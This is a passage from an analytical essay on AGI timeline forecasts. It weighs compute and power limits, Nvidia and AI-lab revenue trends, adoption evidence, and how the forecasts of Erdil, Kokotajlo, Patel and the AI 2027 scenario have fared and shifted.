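| 2032 | $850 billion | 270 gigawatts |

The 2032 run would need more than half of the United States' average electricity use, which is a little under 500 gigawatts. It would also cost more than the American technology giants' total AI spending in 2026, which The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026) puts at $750 billion.

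Even that $750 billion is making investors nervous. Alphabet lost nearly $500 billion in market value in one day in October, after reporting slower advertising growth and keeping its plan to spend up to $205 billion. According to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026), Bank of America estimates that capital spending by the largest data-centre owners could reach $1.16 trillion in 2027 and leave them with negative cash flow of about $163 billion. Five of these companies sold $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026.

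If the two totals are comparable, spending will grow by about 55% in 2027. With chips that provide 30% more computation per dollar, the companies will be able to buy about twice as much computation as in 2026. Training runs can still grow fourfold a year for a while if they use a larger share of the chips or run for longer, but neither the share nor the length can keep increasing for many years.

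Chips are scarce too. Nvidia, the main supplier, says demand still exceeds what it can make. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that the company's commitments to buy components and factory capacity rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in six months. Nvidia expects revenue to grow by 75% in its next financial year. It is also providing $105 billion of credit support for an Ohio data-centre campus that will serve OpenAI, presumably because lenders were unwilling to rely on OpenAI alone.

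Part of the past growth can't happen again. Sharmake, who shared Erdil's 2025 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes much of it to chip manufacturers switching from other customers to AI companies. He expects the trend to stop between 2027 and 2033. At Nvidia the switch is nearly complete, since data centres account for 93% of its sales.

Power is less of a constraint this year than it would be in 2032. Nvidia (2025) announced a partnership to deploy at least 10 gigawatts of its systems for OpenAI. Ten gigawatts is about 2% of American electricity use.

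Kokotajlo expects AI to have automated AI research by the time of the slowdown, so that better software can replace much of the missing growth in hardware. Patel wrote in 2025 that if this doesn't happen, the world could look fairly normal into the 2030s or even the 2040s. Erdil expects a long period of slower progress before his broader economic loop begins, partly because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments.

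### What Nvidia's revenue predicted

The most concrete argument in Erdil's 2025 essay starts with the choice of which trend to extrapolate. No benchmark measures how much of all remote work AI can do, and extrapolating labour's share of American income gives timelines of a century or more. Erdil thought revenue was the most reliable guide, and he chose Nvidia's because the company reports it every quarter and sells to almost everyone who builds AI data centres.

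He then estimated the revenue once AI did all remote work. Wages make up about 60% of American GDP, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of wages, which comes to about $7.4 trillion a year. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so multiplying by four gives $30 trillion. Most other countries have fewer remote jobs, so he reduced the figure to $20 trillion.

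Nvidia's sales were then running at about $157 billion a year and had to double seven times. At roughly one doubling a year, that would take 7 to 8 years, until 2032 or 2033.

Erdil thought growth would slow well before then. Nvidia's revenue had grown linearly since early 2023, adding about $20 billion to its annual rate each quarter, and at that pace it would need about 250 years to get there. He considered this far too pessimistic, but he took the slowing growth rate seriously. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, from under $1 billion to $800 billion, and has since doubled at most twice after inflation. He therefore favoured a middle projection, in which the growth rate falls by about 30% with every doubling. He gave about a 30% chance that remote work would be fully automated within ten years.

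The straight line soon failed:

| Quarter ending | Actual revenue | Straight line from January 2025 | Growth over one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $57.0 billion | $54 billion | 62% |
| January 2026 | $68.1 billion | $59 billion | 73% |
| April 2026 | $81.6 billion | $64 billion | 85% |
| July 2026 | $96.2 billion | $69 billion | 106% |
| October 2026 | $115.8 billion | $74 billion | 103% |

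Nvidia was only slightly above the line in the first row. Its published results were 15% above the line for January and 39% above it for July. By October 2026 the gap was 56%. Growth had sped up at a scale where Erdil expected it to slow.

The July quarter corresponds to $385 billion a year, which is 5.7 doublings short of $20 trillion. The October quarter corresponds to $463 billion, or 5.4 doublings short. If the current doubling time is *T* and growth slows by 30% with each doubling, then *n* doublings take

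*T* × (0.7⁻ⁿ − 1) / ln(1/0.7).

Depending on which trend continues, the revenue now reaches $20 trillion at very different dates:

| Growth after October 2026 | Time needed | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 103% a year throughout | 5.3 years | Early 2032 |
| 75% a year throughout | 6.7 years | Mid-2033 |
| 103% at first, slowing by 30% with each doubling | 16 years | About 2043 |
| A straight line at the latest quarter's increase | 62 years | Late 2080s |

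The date without a slowdown has hardly moved since Erdil wrote, because revenue has grown almost as fast as the simple extrapolation required. The estimate in the third row has changed much more. With the figures of early 2025, the same formula gives over 30 years, which is longer than Erdil's own median of about 20 years, so he can't have relied on this curve alone. The curve now puts the milestone at least 15 years earlier than it did then.

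### Whether chip sales measure automation

A commenter on Sharmake's post called Nvidia's revenue "a really bad proxy" for automation, because it measures the resources going into AI and not what AI produces. This objection is serious because Nvidia's revenue could rise for years while AI replaced hardly any workers, if companies bought chips in the hope of profits that never came.

The $20 trillion threshold is also doubtful. Employers would have little reason to switch to AI if it cost as much as their workers, and chips account for only part of its price. Suppose AI did all remote work for a fifth of present wages, and half of that money was spent on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia's revenue would then be $2 trillion. That is 2.1 doublings from its present level, and at the present growth rate Nvidia would reach it in late 2028. This is not a good reason to expect full automation in 2028, but a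 tenfold uncertainty about the threshold moves the date by more than three years even if growth never slows, and by more than a decade if it slows as Erdil expects.

The revenue of companies that sell AI models is a better measure, since it shows what customers will pay for the work. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI took in about $10 billion and Anthropic about $17 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). At that rate, they would together take in about $108 billion a year, or about 0.5% of Erdil's $20 trillion. The two companies calculate revenue differently, and the sum leaves out what Google and others earn from AI.

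OpenAI's revenue has nearly tripled in a year. If the combined total tripled every year, it would reach $20 trillion in mid-2031, close to the date calculated from Nvidia's revenue. Anthropic's growth slowed from over 140% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, but 47% a quarter would still more than quadruple revenue in a year. OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter was $10.9 billion, larger than its revenue (PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026)), so investors are in effect paying for part of what its customers use.

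### Brains and data centres

Erdil's second way of estimating the date compares AI's inference compute with the computing power of human brains. Because of Moravec's paradox, he expects AI at first to be no more efficient than people at the everyday parts of remote work. If so, AI would need at least as much inference compute as the brains it replaces.

If chips keep improving at the present rate, he estimates that a dollar will buy about 3 × 10²⁰ operations in 2045. Spending $10 trillion a year would provide

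(3 × 10²⁰ × 10¹³) / (3.15 × 10⁷ seconds) ≈ 10²⁶ operations a second.

If a human brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, eight billion people perform about 10²⁵. AI would have roughly ten times that computing power. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips could perform only about 4 × 10²¹ operations a second, equivalent to four million brains.

Matching the computing power of all human brains is a much higher target than the argument requires, since many people don't do remote work and those who do work only part of the time. Suppose 500 million people have jobs they could do remotely and work 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year. The computation their brains do at work would average about 1.1 × 10²³ operations a second over the whole year. That is 28 times the capacity of Nvidia's chips in late 2024. Reaching it would take just under five doublings of that capacity, compared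 with eleven to match all human brains.

Perhaps two of those five doublings have already happened. Customers spent about $100 billion on Nvidia's processors in 2024, and the company has sold over $500 billion of products since. But developers use many of these chips for training, and the figure for the brain could be ten times too high or too low, which is more than three doublings either way. So the comparison is compatible with dates from about now to well into the 2030s. It is also a better guide to when companies could run enough AI workers than to when those workers will be good enough.

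### Revenue per chip and cost per task

Short-timeline forecasters expect AI workers to be worth much more than people for the same amount of compute. A company can train a model once, run any number of copies, and use them first for the best-paid work. Erdil agreed that these advantages would matter eventually but saw no sign of them in AI revenue. In early 2025, the AI industry earned only about $10,000 a year for each H100 chip or its equivalent, close to the world's output per person. That figure had not risen since ChatGPT appeared, though models had improved enormously. He saw no reason to expect a large rise by 2030 and thought it might even fall.

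Anthropic's accounts are evidence against him. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026) reports that in the second quarter of 2026, the company's revenue was 1,368% higher than a year earlier, while its spending on compute and infrastructure was 300% higher. Revenue per dollar of compute was therefore about 3.7 times its level a year earlier. The research firm Sacra calculates that it then fell from $2.08 to $1.72 in the third quarter, which Anthropic attributes mainly to $5 billion of expensive short-term compute.

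This is only a rough test of Erdil's claim, because a dollar of compute doesn't always buy the same number of chips and Anthropic's total includes training. The claim may still hold for the industry as a whole. OpenAI and Anthropic now earn several times what the entire industry did in early 2025, but the number of chips in use has also grown several times over. Anthropic may have found the customers who get the most from each chip, especially programmers.

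For an employer, the important figure is the cost of a completed task. If an attempt costs *a*, checking it costs *v*, and a share *p* of attempts succeed, each completed task costs

(*a* + *v*) / *p*,

provided that the tasks an agent fails can succeed on another try. Take a research task that occupies a person for six hours at $100 an hour, and suppose an attempt by AI costs $50 and checking it takes half an hour. At the 13% success rate that OpenAI measured for such tasks in March 2026, a completed task would cost $769, more than the person's $600. At October's rate of 35% it would cost $286.

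The prices in this example are invented, but real tasks do have such a threshold. As reliability gradually improves, using AI for a task can go from wasting money to saving a lot of it within months, and customers may then start buying in large quantities. This could help explain why Anthropic's revenue grew about fourteenfold in a year. It also means that flat revenue per chip in the past was weak evidence about the future.

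Erdil is right that newly automated work can be expensive at first. Astra's near-perfect run on ARC-AGI-3 cost about 26 times as much per game as the basic fee for a human tester. Meta has warned investors that its new agent app, Muse, requires an enormous amount of computing. But prices fall once the work becomes routine. OpenAI already sells a model for high-volume jobs, such as processing invoices, at half the price of two of its other models.

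### How quickly employers could use it

Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor think even very capable AI will take decades to change the economy. They expect the change to be large and compare it to the Industrial Revolution. Narayanan made the case again in a July 2026 keynote at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, and published the talk in AI as Normal Technology as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026).

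Narayanan divides the process into four stages. First, researchers improve the models. Second, companies turn them into products such as coding agents. Third, early users learn how to work with the products. In software, they began with "vibe coding", which means accepting whatever code the model writes, and have since developed stricter methods. Fourth, whole organisations and industries reorganise around the technology. He says that this last stage takes decades and hasn't really begun even in software engineering. An example of such a change would be agents one day writing huge programs without serious faults, in which case each team might have its own custom software and there might be little reason for software companies to exist.

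His main precedent is electricity. Early factories had one large steam engine that drove every machine through gears and belts. When owners replaced the engine with an electric one and left everything else alone, they gained little. The large gains came about 40 years later, after they realised that electric power could go wherever they needed it and rebuilt factories around the assembly line. This also required new ways of training and hiring workers, and new labour laws. Narayanan expects companies that treat AI as a "drop-in replacement" for employees to be disappointed in the same way.

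He allows one exception, a break with past experience such as the research loop that people with short timelines expect. He takes this possibility seriously but doesn't think any laboratory achievement could suddenly put everyone out of work.

Patel thinks the largest American companies haven't rebuilt their work around AI because it is hard to get ordinary, humanlike labour out of the models, and that stodgy management has little to do with it. In December 2025 he added that AI workers as capable as people would spread extremely fast. Companies take on new employees all the time, and an AI could read all of a firm's messages and documents within minutes. Hiring one would also be less risky than hiring a stranger, because the employer could run more copies of an AI that had already proved itself.

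This is a good reply to the analogy with electricity. Factories had to change their layout to benefit from electric motors because motors were unlike steam engines. An AI that could do everything a remote employee does would fit into the existing organisation, because it would use the same e-mail and documents as everyone else. But this reply applies only to AI without serious gaps. A system that can prove theorems but forgets what the client asked for needs an organisation designed around its weaknesses, and all the models released so far are more like that. So Narayanan's view probably holds for existing AI and Patel's for the AI he expects. Licensing rules and legal liability could still delay humanlike AI in medicine or law, though hardly in every occupation at once.

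Adoption data partly support both cases. In the US Census Bureau's survey of businesses, the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to August 2026 figures from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok. That is a slow rise for a technology that is supposed to be transformative soon. But the survey measures only whether firms use AI, so it misses increased use by firms that had already adopted it. Anthropic's filing suggests that many of these firms now use much more. Nearly 12,000 organisations now spend at least $100,000 a year with the company, compared with fewer than 1,000 a year earlier, and about 250 spend $10 million or more.

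High spending doesn't prove that companies produce more. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching increase in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Releases would rise by 30% if coding had been about 36% of the work and became 2.8 times as fast, while the rest (testing, review and deciding what to build) took as long as before. The missing downloads are a separate problem, since people's need for new software is limited.

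Narayanan would say that software teams haven't yet reorganised, and Patel would say that AI still can't do the other 64% of the work. The study can't show which of them is right. Comparing old companies with new ones built around AI from the start would be more informative, because the new ones have nothing to reorganise. If the new companies also released only 30% more, AI's missing abilities would be the likelier cause.

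The adoption argument bears mainly on forecasts of economic growth. Full automation of remote work depends on what AI *can* do at competitive cost, so that milestone could arrive long before most employers use it. AI companies also use new models in their own research without waiting for other firms to adopt them. Slow adoption could still hold AI companies back by limiting their income. Anthropic has committed about $900.9 billion to compute and infrastructure, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Share Price* (2026). That is 11 times its annualised revenue at the end of October, and the company will struggle to pay for it unless customers keep buying much more AI every year.

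## How both sides' earlier forecasts turned out

AI revenue growth surprised forecasters on both sides. It is also one of the few things they predicted early and precisely enough to score.

In November 2023, Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil published a dialogue about when AI would be able to replace 99% of the jobs that were then fully remote. Kokotajlo's median was about 4 years away (2027), Cotra's about 13 (2036) and Erdil's about 40 (2063). Those dates are still ahead, but Erdil had also made forecasts for the years before then. In a March 2025 conversation with Barnett for Epoch AI, he said he had been too pessimistic about AI's progress in mathematics and revenue.

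Erdil had thought AI might take about twice as long as seemed likely by the time of the conversation to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Models reached it a few months later. He had also expected the leading AI companies to take about ten years to reach revenue of $30–100 billion a year. By March 2025 he thought 2028 or 2029 more likely, but that was still too late, because in the third quarter of 2026 OpenAI's revenue was running at about $40 billion a year and Anthropic's at about $68 billion. He considered revenue the more important of his two mistakes.

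Both mistakes count against the reasoning behind Erdil's 2023 median, though the fact that AI hasn't automated remote work counts slightly in its favour. Suppose Kokotajlo's 2023 distribution gave a 35% chance that AI would do this within three years, and Erdil's gave 3%. Someone who had found the two equally credible should now prefer Erdil's by 97 to 65, or about 3 to 2. If AI still hasn't automated remote work by Kokotajlo's median date in late 2027, the ratio will be only about 2 to 1.

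### Grading *AI 2027*

Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the AI 2027 scenario, have published the most detailed scorecard for a short-timeline forecast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), they concluded that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted.

The table below also includes a survey of forecasts for AI progress in 2025, which Epoch AI discusses in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real software bugs.

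| Forecast | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*: SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Survey: SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 81% |
| *AI 2027*: OpenAI's annualised revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| *AI 2027*: leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| *AI 2027*: leading company's annualised revenue, 2026 | $55 billion | about $68 billion (Anthropic, third quarter) |

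The survey respondents overestimated progress on a programming test and underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two.

The 65% figure depends on how the predictions are combined. Weighting them equally gives an average pace of 75% and a median of 84%. But 7 of the 15 predictions concern compute, which Lifland and Kokotajlo think is a weaker indicator of progress than the other measures. An error in a graph they had published also affects the figure. Time horizons grew at 0.66 times the pace of the curve on that graph, but at 1.04 times the pace of a central forecast from the project's own model.

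In *AI 2027*, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027, starting 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those 21 months become 32, so the same events would run from about December 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo put them slightly later, from mid-2028 to mid-2030, because they expected growth in compute and staff to slow.

The evidence since February points both ways. One of *AI 2027*'s worst scores had been for how much AI speeds up AI research. One of the graders explained in a comment on Second Thoughts that this was mostly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025. METR's November assessment then implied that AI was making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast, which Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* is five months ahead of the scenario.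 But METR would not be surprised if the total acceleration were only 1.3 times, in which case AI's share of it would make progress about 1.24 times as fast.

Time horizons look much worse for the scenario. Its central forecast is that the 80% horizon will reach about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. GPT-6 Astra has a 50% horizon of about one working week. If its 80% horizon is between a tenth and a fifth of that, as with other recent models, it is 4 to 8 hours. That is four or five doublings below the forecast, and closing the gap would take well over a year at the current pace. Naam's reading of OpenAI's internal data is that they have fallen behind the scenario as well. So the scenario's forecasts have been too low for revenue, probably too low for the speed of research, and much too high for the length of work that AI can do reliably.

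The two camps disagreed less about the agents of 2025. *AI 2027* predicted personal assistants that could order a meal but were unreliable and not widely used. Erdil told Patel in April 2025 that agents would probably be able to book a flight by the end of the year. In July, OpenAI advertised its ChatGPT agent with an animation of it booking a trip. Lifland and Kokotajlo say such agents did struggle to find users.

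They grade most of the scenario's qualitative predictions as on pace, though they were judging their own predictions, some of which were easy. They also record a clear miss on the size of the leading company's lead. The scenario put it 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals, but they now think the lead among American companies is two months at most.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), an outside review, rates three of the essay's eight main predictions as on track and one, that open-source models would fade, as clearly wrong. It rates the other four as still open or too early to grade.

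### Patel's bets and his change of mind

In June 2025, Patel said he would bet at even odds on two events. The first was that by 2028 AI would be able to do his small business's taxes as well as a competent manager could in a week, from start to finish, including emailing people for missing invoices. The second was that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as humans do. He disagreed about taxes with Douglas and Bricken, who expected AI to handle this kind of return by the end of 2026.

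Neither of Patel's dates has arrived. Kokotajlo replied at the time that he and Patel hardly disagreed about the taxes. He thought the task was roughly as hard as superhuman coding, and his median forecast for that was early 2028.

Patel changed his mind before either bet was settled. Earlier in 2026, he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years at most. He expected it to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027.

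METR's findings at Anthropic were one reason, but he puts great weight on mathematics. In 2023, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem that had taken its model 88 hours. Ord has objected that there is very little evidence AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel answers that AI solved such a famous problem without those abilities, and that AI research needs them even less, because mathematicians want to understand things, whereas an AI company mainly wants to know whether a new method makes training more efficient or the model smarter.

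Douglas gives the transformer as an example. He argues that researchers could have invented it two years earlier, because many had already seen the value of attention, its central mechanism. A persistent AI that is good at connecting known ideas might find many such combinations.

This is a reasonable argument for faster AI research, but it isn't evidence that AI has become better at the jobs Patel was betting on. In later answers to critics, Patel still says that models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. He has changed his mind about whether people will have to fix that weakness themselves. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026* (2026) treats the gap between clean and messy work as one of the four biggest open questions in AGI forecasting. If automated research turns out slower than Patel expects, his 2025 reasons for expecting a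 longer wait will still apply.

### Who moved, and in which direction

Erdil's dates have moved steadily earlier. Kokotajlo's moved later during 2025 and then earlier again. Both men also changed the event they were forecasting:

| Forecaster | When | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil | November 2023 | AI can replace 99% of the jobs then fully remote | about 2063 |
| Erdil | March 2025 | AI can do any job that could in principle be remote | about 2055 |
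| Erdil | April 2025 | AI can do "literally everything" a remote worker can | about 2045 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | "Full automation" | 2040 |
| Kokotajlo | November 2023 | AI can replace 99% of the jobs then fully remote | about 2027 |
| Kokotajlo | June 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 |
| Kokotajlo | December 2025 | Automated coder | late 2029 |
| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 |
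| Kokotajlo | August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | about the end of 2028 |
| Kokotajlo | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

An automated coder exists when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. A superhuman AI researcher exists when the company would rather rely on AI alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI.

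In conversations about a month apart in the spring of 2025, Erdil gave two estimates that differ by ten years. The wording was slightly different, but both covered essentially all remote work. They are better read as one rough estimate of 20 to 30 years than as a sudden change of mind.

Press reports made the 2025 change in Kokotajlo's forecast look larger than it was. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, following *The Guardian*, reported that he and his co-authors had moved their forecast for autonomous coding from 2027 to the early 2030s. *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る*, by the Japanese technology editor 一色 (2026), gave May 2031 and described a delay of about four years. That date was a representative output of the project's new model, but Kokotajlo's own median for an automated coder was late 2029.

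The forecasters' medians were already somewhat later than 2027 when they published the scenario, so that year was not a good starting point for the comparison either. Lifland told AXRP that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project published a post to correct such misunderstandings.

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains why the dates then moved earlier. New models had continued the fast trend in METR's data, and Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He was also impressed enough by Claude Opus 4.6 to lower the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one. With a doubling every four months, that change alone moves the date about six months earlier. It was a judgement about what the milestone requires, which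 can't be checked against METR's data.

By August the team had grown unhappy with this method, since nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any does. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added forecasts based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers. The dates moved only slightly earlier. The large change came in November, after METR's report, when everyone who wrote the new update came to expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down.

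### Whether to "update all the way"

In 2025, Barnett asked Erdil why he shouldn't adopt short timelines right away if every revision makes his timelines shorter. People call making that jump "updating all the way".

The argument starts from a sound rule. A rational forecaster's probability for a fixed event has no predictable drift, so

probability today = average of the probabilities one might hold tomorrow.

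Suppose someone gives a 30% chance that AI will automate remote work by 2035. They think there is a 40% chance that next year's evidence will raise this estimate to 60%, and a 60% chance that it will lower it to 10%. Their expected estimate next year is 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 10% = 30%, which matches their current estimate, as it should. If it came to 45%, they would already have reason to believe 45%.

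The rule applies to probabilities, but people usually talk about medians, which can drift predictably even when the forecaster makes no mistake. Suppose a forecaster thinks automation has a 40% chance of coming in 2030 and a 60% chance of coming in 2060, and expects to learn which next year. Her median is 2060. Next year it will either stay there or fall to 2030, so on average she expects it to move 12 years earlier. Her probability for 2030 will go to either 100% or zero, but on average she expects it to be 40%, the same as now.

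Median forecasts can also drift later. If an event has the same chance of happening every year and the median wait is ten years, each year without it pushes the median date back by a year. After one such year, the probability that it will happen by the original date falls from 50% to 46%. This fall exactly balances the 7% chance that the event would have happened during the year and raised the probability to 100%.

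Erdil's simpler answer to Barnett was that he hadn't revised his own view often enough to show a bias. If we count his two estimates from 2025 as one, he has made two revisions since 2023, both towards earlier dates. Two revisions would go in the same direction half the time even if each were equally likely to go either way. Before he knew much about AI, he might have put 30% annual growth 200 years away, which would add a third revision towards earlier dates. But that one came from learning about the subject, so it tells us little about how he responds to news.

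The specific mistakes he has named are the stronger evidence against him. He expected revenue growth to slow as the companies got bigger, but it repeatedly slowed less than he expected. Someone who notices an error like that should correct the underlying assumption in every forecast that relies on it.

Even if the bias is real, he couldn't work out from it how far to move. His median fell by 23 years between 2023 and 2026, ignoring the changes in wording. If that was only 80% as far as the evidence justified, the right date is about 2034, and if it was only two-thirds as far, the right date is 2028 or 2029. Barnett wanted him to update as far as Barnett's own view, but the same argument could have been used to justify updating to Kokotajlo's.

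Kokotajlo's record shows how the advice to update all the way can go wrong. At the end of 2025, his dates had been getting later for most of a year, as had many other people's, according to an expert quoted by Antena 3. Updating all the way then would have taken him further from the view he holds now. The April update was subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!"

Many people moved towards short timelines in November 2026, but most of them were reacting to the same METR report, so their shifts are not independent evidence. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi thinks much of this shift came from people who should have updated earlier. Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were moving, so the report should not have surprised anyone who believed them. If he is right, these people had underreacted, since they could have predicted their own revisions. But he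 also worries that some are now overreacting, and he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

Checking whether a forecaster is biased requires their probabilities for the same event by the same date, recorded many times. The AI Futures Project's regular updates are beginning to provide such a series, but Erdil's four estimates don't, because the wording of the event changed each time.
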